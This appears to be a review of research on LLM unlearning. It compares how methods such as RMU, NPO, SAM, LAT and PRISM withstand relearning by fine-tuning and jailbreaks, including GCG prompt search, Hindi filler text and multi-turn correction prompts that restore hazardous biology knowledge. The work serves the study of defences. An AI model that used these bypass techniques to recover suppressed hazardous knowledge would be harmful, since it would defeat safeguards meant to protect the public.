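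### From activations to weights

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well under the worst changes to its activations. Prompts and changes to the early weights can both affect the later layers only through the activations those layers receive. LAT could therefore protect against attacks that the developer has never seen, whether they use prompts or change the early weights.

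Combined with RMU, LAT adds a disturbance $\delta_t$ to the activation $M_\theta(t)$ at each token $t$ of the forget text before RMU's loss compares it with the random target $c\,\mathbf{u}$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\left\|M_\theta(t)+\delta_t-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. An adversary chooses $\delta_t$, within a fixed limit on its size, to make the forget text as easy as possible to predict. The model has to reach the random target in spite of it.

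Sheshadri and colleagues reported that LAT made chat models more robust to jailbreaks and made relearning harder in a separate set of unlearned models. One training technique can therefore help with both problems, though not necessarily both in the same model.

Yan and colleagues got much worse results when they used RMU, with and without LAT, to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Besides the verbatim score, they used a question score, which measures how closely the model's answers about the books match the correct ones. The original model had a verbatim score of 99.7 and a question score of 45.9. Fine-tuning the unlearned models on 100 examples from the books for 50 steps raised the verbatim score from 0.4 to 91.9 for plain RMU and from 1.0 to 93.9 for RMU with LAT. The question score rose from 10.9 to 47.8 for plain RMU and from 6.0 to 49.3 with LAT. With 200 examples, plain RMU had recovered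 less than the LAT version after 50 steps (33.8 against 75.3 on the verbatim score) but more after 100 steps (91.0 against 82.2).

LAT did improve the model in another respect. Yan and colleagues asked questions from the retain set, which consists of fan-wiki text about the series, and plain RMU scored only 14.9 after unlearning, compared with 46.4 for the version with LAT. A badly damaged model may need some fine-tuning just to start working again, which would make it look slower to relearn and hide some benefit from LAT. But both versions recovered nearly everything in the end. One likely reason is that the adversary in this version of LAT disturbs a single layer, the seventh, and leaves the weights alone. A fine-tuning attacker can change all the layers that come after it. (RMU with LAT, NPO with SAM and TAR all reappear in the comparison of twelve methods.)

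### Smoothing activations and weights together

Yan and colleagues compared these methods with their own, PRISM, which combines a defence against jailbreaks with a defence against relearning. Because the two parts are separate, PRISM allows an unusually direct test of whether each part helps only against the attack it was built for.

The part aimed at jailbreaks works on the activations. Yan and colleagues first train a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell forget-set text from harmless text by looking at one layer of the original model. To make the probe robust, they also train it on altered activations

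$$z_{\text{adv}}=z+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_z)$$

where $z$ is the original activation, $g_z$ is the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to $z$, and $\varepsilon$ is small. This shifts every number in $z$ by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the probe's error larger. The finished probe then stays fixed while the language model learns to give forget-set text activations that the probe classes as harmless:

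$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}=-\log p(\text{harmless}\mid h_\theta(x))$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's activation for a forget-set text $x$. Yan and colleagues start from earlier findings that successful jailbreaks move the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. Their training moves the activations of forget-set text in the same direction. They argue that this increases the distance an attack has to move them. This reasoning is hard to follow, because if the activations already resemble those of harmless prompts, it is not obvious why an attack would need to move them at all.

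The part aimed at relearning is SAM, applied to the sum of the probe loss and the NPO loss. A third component protects general ability. If $g_f$ is the forget gradient and $g_r$ the retain gradient, PRISM uses

$$g_f^{\perp}=g_f-\frac{\langle g_f,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|_2^2}\,g_r$$

which removes the part of the forgetting update that lies along the retain gradient. To first order, a forgetting step then leaves the retain loss unchanged. SAM accounts for most of the extra cost of the method, adding about 35% to the time per training step.

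Yan and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran a relearning attack on the Harry Potter books. All the versions scored zero on the forgotten text before the attack.

| Version | Retain score before attack | Retain score, 50 steps | Verbatim score, 100 steps | Question score, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 49.6 | 46.6 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| Without activation smoothing | 36.5 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 41.0 |
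| Without weight smoothing | 45.6 | 13.5 | 16.7 | 32.3 |
| Without gradient separation | 32.6 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 29.1 |

Activation smoothing, the component built against jailbreaks, also helped against relearning. Without it, the question score after 100 steps was eight points higher. Removing SAM, the component meant to resist relearning, made no real difference to that score but more than doubled the verbatim score. So SAM seems to make exact wording harder to recover, while activation smoothing seems to do more to keep knowledge of the content from being recovered.

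However, that division rests on small differences. Yan and colleagues also tried the probe at twelve layers, and the verbatim score after 100 steps ranged from 6.7 to 20.1. At five of those layers, it was higher than without activation smoothing. The question score was more consistent, staying below 41.0 at every layer, usually by one to four points. Activation smoothing probably reduces relearning of content, but by less than the eight points shown in the table.

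PRISM's ablations tested only relearning, so only indirect comparisons can address whether SAM contributes to its resistance to jailbreaks. On Llama-2, NPO with SAM had lower jailbreak rates than NPO with a retain loss, but the same was not consistently true on Ministral. Adding the probe and the gradient separation to NPO with SAM, which makes the full PRISM method, lowered the rates a little more. On Llama-2, the multi-turn rate fell from 24.1% to 19.6%, and the two rates with a supplied opening fell from 32.5% to 29.3% and from 30.7% to 27.9%.

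Over-forgetting could account for some of this. PRISM's Llama-2 model scored 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and it refused every prompt in XSTest, which Yan and colleagues use to detect excessive refusal. The original model refused 88% of them. The Ministral results are better evidence, because the PRISM model was less damaged than the NPO with SAM model but at least as hard to jailbreak. It scored 38.5% on MMLU, compared with 23.8% for NPO with SAM, and its jailbreak rates were slightly lower, at 7.8% against 8.5% for the multi-turn attack and 16.4% against 22.1% with 20 tokens supplied.

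Another measurement suggests that the two kinds of smoothing overlap. Yan and colleagues measured how far the activations for 100 forget-set examples lay from the probe's decision boundary. The closest tenth lay within 0.135 of the boundary in the original model and within 0.693 after PRISM. For NPO with SAM, which doesn't train against the probe, the figure was 0.612. Smoothing the weights may therefore also move the activations, but they didn't measure plain NPO, so unlearning alone may have caused the increase.

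### The collapse of NPO with SAM

Yan and colleagues also report that NPO with SAM suffered a "catastrophic collapse" when they attacked it. Its retain score fell from 32.8 to 8.7 in the first 50 steps of fine-tuning on the Harry Potter books, which ought to improve a damaged model. They speculate that SAM leaves the weights in an unstable position, where a small change does great harm.

The collapse was temporary, with the retain score back at 29 after 75 steps and at 60.7 after 100. It also happened without SAM. In a run with 100 examples, NPO with a retain loss fell from 30.3 to 6.0, while NPO with SAM fell only to 18.4. The ablation table shows that removing SAM from PRISM made the drop far worse. Unlearning with NPO seems to leave a model fragile with or without SAM.

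A model can have a low relearning score because it has stopped working, rather than because it resists relearning. At 50 steps, NPO with SAM had a question score of zero on the forgotten books, but it could hardly answer questions about anything. By 100 steps it worked again, and it had recovered about as much as plain NPO on the question score (35.4 against 34.1) and somewhat less on the verbatim score (15.6 against 20.6). A fair comparison therefore uses points where the models work about equally well. PRISM still shows more resistance on this dataset when compared that way. After 75 steps its retain score was 61.6, similar to the others at 100 steps, while its verbatim score was 5.4 and its question score 16.8.

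None of these methods did much to prevent relearning on news articles. After 100 steps of relearning, the verbatim scores were 56.0 for PRISM, 53.3 for NPO with SAM and 57.8 for NPO with a retain loss, close to the original model's 58.3.

### Newer defences

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) introduces LIRA, a defence built against jailbreaks. LIRA trains a model so that a harmful instruction produces internal activations like those of a harmless one. A stronger version alternates between training the middle third of the layers to treat harmful and harmless instructions alike and training the first third to get harmful instructions past that defence.

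The adversary in this training changes the model's weights, while the attack in the test changes only the prompt. The methods still blocked over 99% of attacks by PEZ, a gradient-based prompt search that Easley and Farquhar allowed 60 tokens. That supports the idea behind using SAM against jailbreaks. But the models in the jailbreak test had not unlearned a topic. Unlearning cybersecurity was a separate task, for which Easley and Farquhar trained the model with a classifier instead of pairs of harmful and harmless instructions.

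Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, targets relearning alone. They found that a model's activations on forget-set text vary mostly along a few directions, that ordinary unlearning changes mainly those directions, and that relearning restores them first. Their simplified theory gives the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker reverses in $T$ steps as roughly

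$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Changes along directions with little variance take much longer to undo, so MCU leaves out the high-variance directions when it computes the forget loss.

Xiao and colleagues tested resistance to relearning on Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 80% of the forget set and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. Adding MCU to a combination of two existing techniques lowered accuracy after relearning from 29.7% to 26.4% on biology and from 37.2% to 31.6% on cybersecurity. Adding SAM instead lowered cybersecurity accuracy further, to 28.5%, but raised biology accuracy to 31.4%. The biology set has only 144 questions, so the test used about 29 of them, and a difference of a few points on biology could be due to chance.

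They ran no jailbreaks and leave them to future work. MCU would be a particularly good method to test, because its theory covers only how fast gradient descent restores changes to the weights. Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, so the theory gives no reason to expect protection against jailbreaks. If MCU nevertheless made jailbreaks harder, that would be strong evidence that resistance to the two attacks has a common source.

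Xiao and colleagues retested SAM with a much heavier relearning attack than Fan, Jia and colleagues had used. It made up to 100 passes through the data instead of three, and they recorded the highest accuracy reached after smoothing out short-term fluctuations. Adding SAM to NPO changed post-attack accuracy from 66.7% to 61.9% on biology and from 57.1% to 57.7% on cybersecurity. SAM had appeared to stop jailbreaks completely when used with NPO, but little of its protection against relearning remained under the heavier attack. It helped more with some other methods. In one combination with RMU, it lowered biology accuracy from 47.6% to 33.0%, although MMLU also fell by more than six points.

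## Twelve unlearning methods compared on relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks

To tell whether unlearning methods that resist relearning generally resist jailbreaks too, researchers have to run the same attacks on many methods. Adding a defence to one method can only show what that defence does. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods this way. They made the most direct claim on the question so far, that resistance to jailbreaks corresponds more closely to resistance to in-domain relearning than to resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning. They first released the study in October 2025 and have since revised it for WSDM 2027, a conference on web search and data mining.

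### The methods and the attack budgets

The comparison covers twelve methods. Five are output-based (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO with SAM and NPO with IRM), four work on activations (RMU, RR, RMU with LAT and TAR), and three train a specific response (ELM, DPO and IDK+AP). Three of the twelve are new here.

SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. If $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer of $n$ tokens, its loss comes to

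$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\pi^{\beta/n}\right)$$

The exponent $1/n$ turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token. Without it, a long answer would look forgotten even before unlearning, because any particular long text is improbable.

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is meant to make forgetting persist when the data changes. It also trains the model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, during unlearning. IDK+AP trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions about the forget topic and to answer other questions normally.

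Fan and colleagues applied all twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with biology as the topic to forget and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They tuned the learning rate and the weight of the retain loss, and took the settings for several methods from Che and colleagues. Then they attacked each unlearned model by fine-tuning it in two ways.

| Stage | Training data | Steps | Examples per step | Examples in total |
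|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Biology forget set | 125 | 4 | 500 |
| In-domain relearning | Biology forget set | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Out-of-domain fine-tuning | GSM8K, SST-2 or MNLI | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |

In SST-2, a model classifies a phrase from a film review as positive or negative, and in MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Neither task involves biology. The README for the researchers' released code, OPTML-Group's *Unlearn-FullStack*, lists 16 examples per step for this attack instead of 32, which would halve the total to 4,000.

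The relearning attack is nearly as long as the unlearning it is meant to undo, and much heavier than the one in the SAM study by Fan, Jia and colleagues. The attacker also has the real forget set. Hu and colleagues required text that couldn't answer the test questions by itself, but Fan and colleagues describe no such condition, so part of the recovery they measure may be new learning.

For jailbreaks they used enhanced GCG, the search that Łucki and colleagues built. According to the README, it optimises the added text on five questions for up to 1,500 iterations, with the same search options for every model. This makes the ranking fairer than in the original experiments, where some changes to the search were specific to RMU. The same options can still suit some models better than others, so a failed search may mean only that the options were wrong for that model.

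The main measure is letter accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Fan and colleagues argue that this is too narrow, so they add an entailment score. The model writes out an answer, using two harmless worked examples in the prompt as a guide to the format, and a second model judges whether the correct answer follows from it. The score is the share of questions where it does. The researchers applied both measures to the fine-tuning attacks but only letter accuracy to the jailbreaks, so their central comparison relies on the measure they consider too narrow.

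### Which methods resisted which attacks

Both kinds of fine-tuning brought back unlearned knowledge. In-domain relearning recovered more with 400 examples than unrelated fine-tuning did with 8,000, so the topic of the training text evidently has a large effect on how much knowledge returns.

The table gives the results in words because Fan and colleagues present most of them as charts. A dash marks a case where they draw no separate conclusion about the method.

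| Methods | In-domain relearning | Out-of-domain fine-tuning | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO | Generally the most resistant without an added defence | Less resistant than activation-based methods, at least for NPO against RMU | Generally more resistant than activation-based methods |
| NPO + SAM, NPO + IRM | Better than NPO | Better than NPO | Much better than without the defence |
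| RMU, RR | Less resistant than output-based methods | More resistant, at least for RMU against NPO | Generally vulnerable |
| RMU + LAT | No consistent gain over RMU | No consistent gain over RMU | No clear gain |
| TAR | Better than RMU | Better than RMU | Much better than without the defence |
| ELM | Less resistant than output-based methods | Less resistant than DPO | Almost no resistance |
| DPO | Less resistant than output-based methods | The most resistant of the response-based methods | – |
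| IDK+AP | – | Less resistant than DPO | Almost unchanged by the attack |

The jailbreak results are closer to the relearning results than to the unrelated fine-tuning results. Output-based methods resist relearning and jailbreaks better than RMU and RR do, but RMU and RR better resist unrelated fine-tuning. ELM also fits the pattern, since it does badly under both relearning and jailbreaks.

Fan and colleagues compare relearning and unrelated fine-tuning to two kinds of failure that researchers already distinguish in other models: failure on inputs designed to break the model, and failure on ordinary inputs that differ from its training data. Relearning resembles the first because it is a deliberate attempt to recover what was unlearned, whereas a customer who fine-tunes a model on arithmetic isn't trying to recover anything. Fan and colleagues want developers to report results for both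 kinds of fine-tuning, because an unlearning method can cope well with one and badly with the other.

The evidence for the reversal is more limited than the general statement suggests. The only pair named is NPO and RMU, and only for letter accuracy. DPO complicates the comparison further because it is the best of its family under unrelated fine-tuning but not consistently under relearning.

They also tested quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the weights without any training data. Reducing them to 4 bits left NPO's biology accuracy at 0.28 and its MMLU score at 0.46. RMU's biology accuracy went from 0.27 to 0.26, while its MMLU score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. So a change to the weights doesn't bring the knowledge back just by being a change to the weights. (On the Harry Potter books it can. There, 4-bit storage raised the NPO model's score for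 knowledge of the forgotten books from 2.10 to 30.30.)

### The defences, and LAT as the exception

SAM, IRM and TAR improved resistance to relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks, although none was designed for all three. The SAM result agrees with the earlier finding that SAM helps against some prompts. It is also the study's best evidence that resistance to all three has a common cause, because NPO with and without SAM differ by only one component.

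IRM trains the model on GSM8K during unlearning, and GSM8K is also one of the three datasets in the out-of-domain attack, so the model's resistance to that attack partly reflects training on the same data. The results for SST-2, MNLI and jailbreaks are a better test of whether the benefit extends beyond that data.

LAT did not consistently improve RMU's resistance to any of these attacks. Fan and colleagues think it gives only local protection, so the model withstands the disturbances it trained on but remains vulnerable to similar ones. They compare it to adversarial logit pairing, a defence for image classifiers that looked strong until other researchers tested it with stronger attacks. As evidence, they plot the forget loss around the final weights, and the surface is much smoother for TAR than for RMU with LAT. But the plot omits plain RMU, so it doesn't show whether LAT made the surface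 rougher or just failed to smooth it.

LAT does at least behave as the claimed link would predict, because it fails against relearning and against jailbreaks.

### A correlation without a coefficient

Fan and colleagues plot the twelve methods' robustness to jailbreaks against their robustness to each kind of fine-tuning. They describe a positive correlation with robustness to relearning and a looser fit with robustness to unrelated fine-tuning. Neither version of the study includes a correlation coefficient, and the README describes no step that would calculate one, so the claim rests on how the plot looks.

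Twelve data points may be enough to suggest that two attacks are related, but they are much less useful for showing that one relationship is closer than another, because each correlation has its own error. Suppose, for illustration, that jailbreak robustness had a correlation of 0.7 with relearning robustness and 0.4 with robustness to unrelated fine-tuning, and that the two kinds of fine-tuning robustness had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Williams's test, a standard way to compare two correlations that share a variable, gives $t = 1.24$ with nine degrees of freedom. If the two true correlations were equal, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in four. If the 0.7 were 0.9 instead, the resulting larger difference would occur about one time in a hundred.

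Even that calculation treats the methods as independent, although several are variations on NPO or RMU. If output-based methods do well under both attacks and most of the others do badly, the plot will slope upwards even when the methods within each family rank in completely different orders under the two attacks. Response-based methods also have higher letter accuracy than the others before any attack, and this difference appears on both axes when the plot uses accuracy after the attack.

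### Do relearning and jailbreaks work for the same reason?

Fan and colleagues attribute the correlation to relearning and jailbreaks both being worst-case tests driven by data from the forgotten topic. In-domain relearning trains on biology text, and enhanced GCG uses biology questions to search for its prompt, whereas training on film reviews uses no biology data.

The part about data is plausible because it agrees with the large advantage of relearning over unrelated fine-tuning, and with the experiment in which Hu and colleagues recovered a pair of names by training on half of the pair.

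The term "worst-case" is harder to accept. Relearning runs ordinary training on forget-set text rather than searching for the most damaging change to the weights. The out-of-domain attack runs the same kind of training on other text. Enhanced GCG does search for the most effective prompt, although it may not find it. Relearning shares a topic with the jailbreaks, but it is "worst-case" only in the sense that it recovers more than the out-of-domain attack.

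That difference in strength could create the pattern on its own. A weak attack moves most models only a little, so a larger part of the differences between them is noise, and noise lowers a correlation. The classical formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, that is, the share of the variation between models that is real. Take a true correlation of 0.7 between jailbreaks and both kinds of fine-tuning. If the reliability is 0.8 for jailbreaks, 0.9 for relearning and 0.4 for unrelated fine-tuning, the expected correlations are 0.59 and 0.40. Jailbreaks would then look more closely related to relearning even though the true relationships were identical. These reliabilities are invented, and averaging over three datasets would make the out-of-domain result less noisy. But the study gives no way to rule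 the possibility out.

The relearning attack could be shortened, perhaps to ten steps, until it recovers only as much as unrelated fine-tuning. If relearning still matched the jailbreak ranking of the models better than unrelated fine-tuning did, the topic of the data would better explain the original pattern. If it didn't, the pattern probably came from the strength of the attack.

### Resistance or damage?

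Another explanation, from Fan and colleagues, is that output-based methods may resist jailbreaks because they damage the model's ability to write, which stops it from revealing what it knows.

Their other measurements make this a serious concern. NPO and RMU have almost the same biology accuracy before any attack, but NPO scores 14 points lower on MMLU and does far worse on tasks where the model has to write an answer. NPO also pushes the scores for all four answer letters close to zero and makes them nearly equal, while meaningless tokens get the highest scores. Letter accuracy compares the four letters only with one another, so it looks normal even for a model that would never print any of them. RMU mostly keeps the original range of scores and changes which letter scores highest.

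Several other methods that did well against jailbreaks also damage the model. TAR loses much more ability on written tasks than RMU does, and IDK+AP is much worse than DPO at keeping general ability. If damage makes a model both harder to jailbreak and slower to relearn, the two kinds of resistance would correlate across methods even if no method had made the knowledge itself harder to reach.

This argument has a gap, however. A jailbroken model can score well here without writing anything, because the tester only checks which letter is most probable. Poor writing would therefore matter only if it came with damage to the ranking of the letters, or made it harder for the search to find a useful prompt. Both are possible. Fan and colleagues offer the argument tentatively and don't test it.

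An independent experiment with released models fills part of this gap. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned biology. Five came from the research group behind the twelve-method study, and the RMU model came from Scale AI, an AI data company. These models may not be the same files that Fan and colleagues tested. The post's author fine-tuned each model on GSM8K and measured its percentage accuracy before and after. The original model scored 73.2% on biology.

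| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Recovery gap | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 41.4 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU + IRM | 34.0 | 57.8 | 23.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 27.7 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 22.5 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO + IRM | 27.2 | 44.3 | 17.1 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK+AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

GradDiff is the clearest case of an unlearning method damaging the model. Before fine-tuning, the model's MMLU score was at the level of random guessing, so its low biology score was not evidence that biology knowledge had been removed. Training on arithmetic repaired the model, and its biology score rose with its general score. A jailbreak that failed before this repair would not have been evidence of successful unlearning.

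Among the other five models, those with more general ability before fine-tuning tended to recover more biology, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Five models are too few to establish much, and leaving out GradDiff after seeing its result makes the pattern look stronger. Still, anyone who repeats the twelve-method comparison should check whether jailbreaks and relearning remain correlated among models with similar general ability.

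The same post also contains evidence against damage as a complete explanation. The model unlearned with NPO and IRM wrote incoherently, yet its letter accuracy rose by 17 points to 44% after an attack. A random shift in which letter comes first would have left accuracy near 25%, so the score suggests that the model still carried some information about the right answers, although the author attributes the rise to such a shift rather than genuine recovery.

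Letter accuracy can understate damage before an attack and overstate useful recovery after it. In another test, the author removed directions from RMU's activations and read what the model wrote on questions whose answers had changed. Only 40% of the texts gave reasoning that supported the correct answer. Another 23% didn't support the chosen letter, and 37% contradicted it or made no sense. The samples were small, and much of the contradictory writing was already present on questions that RMU had answered correctly all along.

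### The puzzle of IDK+AP

The comparison puts IDK+AP and ELM in the same family, but jailbreaks hardly affected one and almost completely defeated the other. One would expect a model that has learned to say "I don't know" to be about as easy to jailbreak as a refusal model.

The released IDK+AP model refused none of a set of plainly harmful requests, while the original Llama model refused 98% of them, so a general habit of refusing can't explain its stability. Removing activation directions raised its biology accuracy only from 34.9% to 42.1%, compared with a rise from 26.6% to 56.4% for NPO. It also gained little after arithmetic training, so it was the most stable of the released models that recovered anything under both attacks.

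Its biology accuracy was also among the highest before the attacks, at about 35%, and its MMLU score was well below RMU's. Some of the stability may come from damage that none of these attacks repaired. Fan and colleagues reduced the damage by training the model with DPO for a few passes before switching to IDK+AP. They think the refusal examples are otherwise too abrupt a change for the model. If the gentler version resisted relearning and jailbreaks as well, damage would be a much less likely explanation for this method's stability.

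### Does unrelated fine-tuning really rank the methods differently?

The post's table also challenges the claim's other half, that out-of-domain fine-tuning ranks the methods differently from jailbreaks. After training on arithmetic, RMU recovered almost everything it had unlearned and ended 20 points above NPO. Fan and colleagues report the reverse for this pair. In the post, the RMU models resist fine-tuning least, output-based methods do better, adding IRM helps, and IDK+AP hardly changes. Fan and colleagues found a similar order for *jailbreaks*. On the post's models, unrelated fine-tuning might have predicted jailbreak resistance about as well as relearning does in the twelve-method study.

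RMU's resistance also looks doubtful because of earlier results. Łucki and colleagues revived biology knowledge in RMU models with text from outside the forget set, as did Doshi and Stickland. The post used arithmetic, which is further from biology than that text, so the recovery it found can't come from related biology in the training data.

The two results conflict, but they aren't strictly comparable. Scale AI's RMU model may have been unlearned with different settings from the RMU model in the comparison, and the fine-tuning runs may have differed in length or learning rate. Fan and colleagues also used three datasets, while the post used one. But if such details can reverse the order of RMU and NPO, then the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain robustness depends on more than a method's family. The post includes no jailbreak tests, so it provides no direct evidence on whether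 the correlation would change.

### What has been repeated, and by whom

In the revised version, Fan and colleagues repeat part of their comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba. They test only NPO and RMU, and the tests include relearning but not jailbreaks. The results can support the difference in relearning between those two methods, but not the link between relearning and jailbreaks. Even with a jailbreak test, two methods would be too few to establish a correlation, since two points always lie on a line.

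The evidence on the link between resisting relearning and resisting jailbreaks comes from one base model, one forgotten topic and one type of automated prompt search. Fan and colleagues list the narrow choice of input attacks as a limitation and suggest trying examples placed in the prompt and more advanced prompting techniques. They also recommend human evaluation, because automatic scores can miss changes in how a model behaves.

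The study isn't independent of the earlier work on SAM either. Chongyu Fan and Sijia Liu co-wrote both papers, and members of the same group also developed SimNPO and NPO with IRM. The relearning attack follows the SAM paper and the out-of-domain attack follows the IRM paper, so each of these defences was tested against a type of attack its developers had already used on it. Reusing the attacks keeps the experiments comparable and doesn't make the results wrong, but the agreement between the SAM paper and the twelve-method study would be stronger confirmation if another group had chosen the attacks.

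## Other prompts and other forget targets

The twelve-method comparison used optimised prompts and tested knowledge of hazardous biology. If resistance to relearning and resistance to jailbreaks are linked in general, the link should also appear with prompts that an ordinary user might type and with topics unrelated to weapons.

### Simple changes to the prompt

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried prompts that need no search. They had a language model turn WMDP's biology questions into conversations or poems, remove or replace the technical terms, or translate the questions. They also put English, Latin or Hindi filler text in front of the original questions. Two of the eight unlearning methods they tested are new to this report: PB&J, which projects the model's activations, and RepNoise, which its developers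 built as a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The models came from three families (Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3).

The best-known result is for ELM on Zephyr-7B, which scored 57.3% with the Hindi filler. This should be compared with about 30% on unaltered questions, although the paper's table lists 18.3%. That figure is inconsistent with the rest of its row, where the model gave a usable answer to 94% of the questions and got 30.5% of those right, or 28.6% overall. The row's other entries are identical to those for questions translated into Vietnamese, so a copying error is likely. Letter accuracy, the usual WMDP measure, is unaffected by this problem. It rose from 30.2% to 55.1% with the filler, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr.

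The next table gives letter accuracy in per cent for the eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General ability is the score on a 100-question version of MMLU.

| Method | General ability | Before | Hindi filler | Highest of ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 58.1 | 32.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| PB&J | 61.2 | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| RR | 58.5 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 |
| RMU + LAT | 50.1 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
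| TAR | 49.6 | 27.1 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| RMU | 53.3 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| GradDiff | 45.6 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| RepNoise | 37.2 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.8 |

Only ELM lost much of its unlearning. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so the highest of ten will usually beat the starting score by a point or two even if no prompt works. TAR's four-point rise may be a small real effect, because all three kinds of filler raised accuracy on this model and on a second TAR model.

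ELM failed on every base model. Putting the Hindi filler before the question raised its accuracy from 28.9% to 47.2% on Mistral and from 33.0% to 53.7% on another Llama version. Translating the question itself into Hindi left the Zephyr model at 29.3%, so the increase comes from the filler. Jang and colleagues suggest that how the model splits Hindi text into tokens disrupts the suppression, but they don't test this. The filler may instead keep the model from detecting the hazardous topic, as the prefixes in enhanced GCG are meant to do.

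Some apparent recoveries with RMU were changes in formatting. The Zephyr model unlearned with RMU replied with one of the four letters to only 37% of the questions. One Hindi translation raised that share to 52% and the proportion of correct replies from 14.3% to 17.6%, but letter accuracy stayed at 30%. The prompt made the model answer more often without improving its knowledge. Jang and colleagues think formatting explains many of the recoveries reported in earlier studies.

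The study did not test relearning, so any comparison has to use results from elsewhere. ELM and TAR fit the expected link. ELM also does badly under relearning and offers almost no resistance to optimised jailbreaks, while TAR resists relearning better than RMU does. RMU and RR don't fit, because relearning restores a lot of their knowledge and these prompts restored none. The Llama models cover the same eight methods that Che and colleagues tested, and probably come from the same release. If so, the strongest tampering attack raised seven of the eight methods to 50% or more, while simple prompts raised only one that far. A model that fails against simple prompts is probably weak in other ways too, but passing such a test is little evidence that it resists relearning.

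### Asking the model to try again

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether telling a model its answer is wrong brings back unlearned knowledge. They used gradient ascent, NPO or RMU to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology, then asked each WMDP question in two rounds.

In the second round they used three kinds of follow-up. The first told the model that its answer was wrong and asked for the right one. The second also barred it from repeating its first answer. The third only asked it to reconsider, without hinting whether its first answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the versions of gradient ascent and NPO that add ordinary training on a retain set.

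| Model | First answer | Told it was wrong | Told, first answer barred | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.7 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 48.0 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.4 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 25.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 32.7 |
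| Zephyr, NPO | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 29.2 |

The scores in the middle columns look more dramatic than they are, because random guessing would score 50% there instead of the usual 25%. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the questions right at first. If it then picks at random from the other three options whenever it was wrong, it gets a third of the remaining 75% right, which adds another 25 percentage points. Scores of 70% are still far above this baseline.

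The last column is the fair test because the follow-up contains no hint about the answer. Asking the Llama model unlearned with NPO to reconsider raised its accuracy by 27 points, as much as some fine-tuning attacks do. The same request raised the accuracy of Zephyr's NPO model by 11 points and had no effect on the RMU version of either base model.

The model's ranking of the options may explain why a second attempt works. Three of the unlearned models that Pan and Wang tested (one with NPO and two with gradient ascent) scored exactly 24.90% on the first attempt, which is what would happen if each gave the same letter to every question. Once the tester rules out that letter, the model has to choose among the other three. Llama unlearned with NPO then got 61% of its earlier mistakes right, where guessing would give 33%. Unlearning seems to have put a wrong option on top while leaving much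 of the ranking below it intact, which a test that records only the first choice would miss.

For RMU the corresponding figure was 37%, barely better than guessing. But when told that its answer was wrong, the Llama model unlearned with RMU changed it only 18% of the time, while the original model almost always did. Pan and Wang call this rigidity and doubt that it reflects deeper erasure. Similarly, when they raised the learning rate of gradient ascent and NPO, less knowledge came back in the second round, but the models also stopped changing their answers.

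In another experiment, a simulated user asked the model several questions and corrected its mistakes before the final WMDP question. On Llama, knowledge came back whatever the conversation was about, even when the earlier questions were open questions on an unrelated subject. On Zephyr, earlier multiple-choice questions restored the most knowledge. Fine-tuning on arithmetic has a similar effect.

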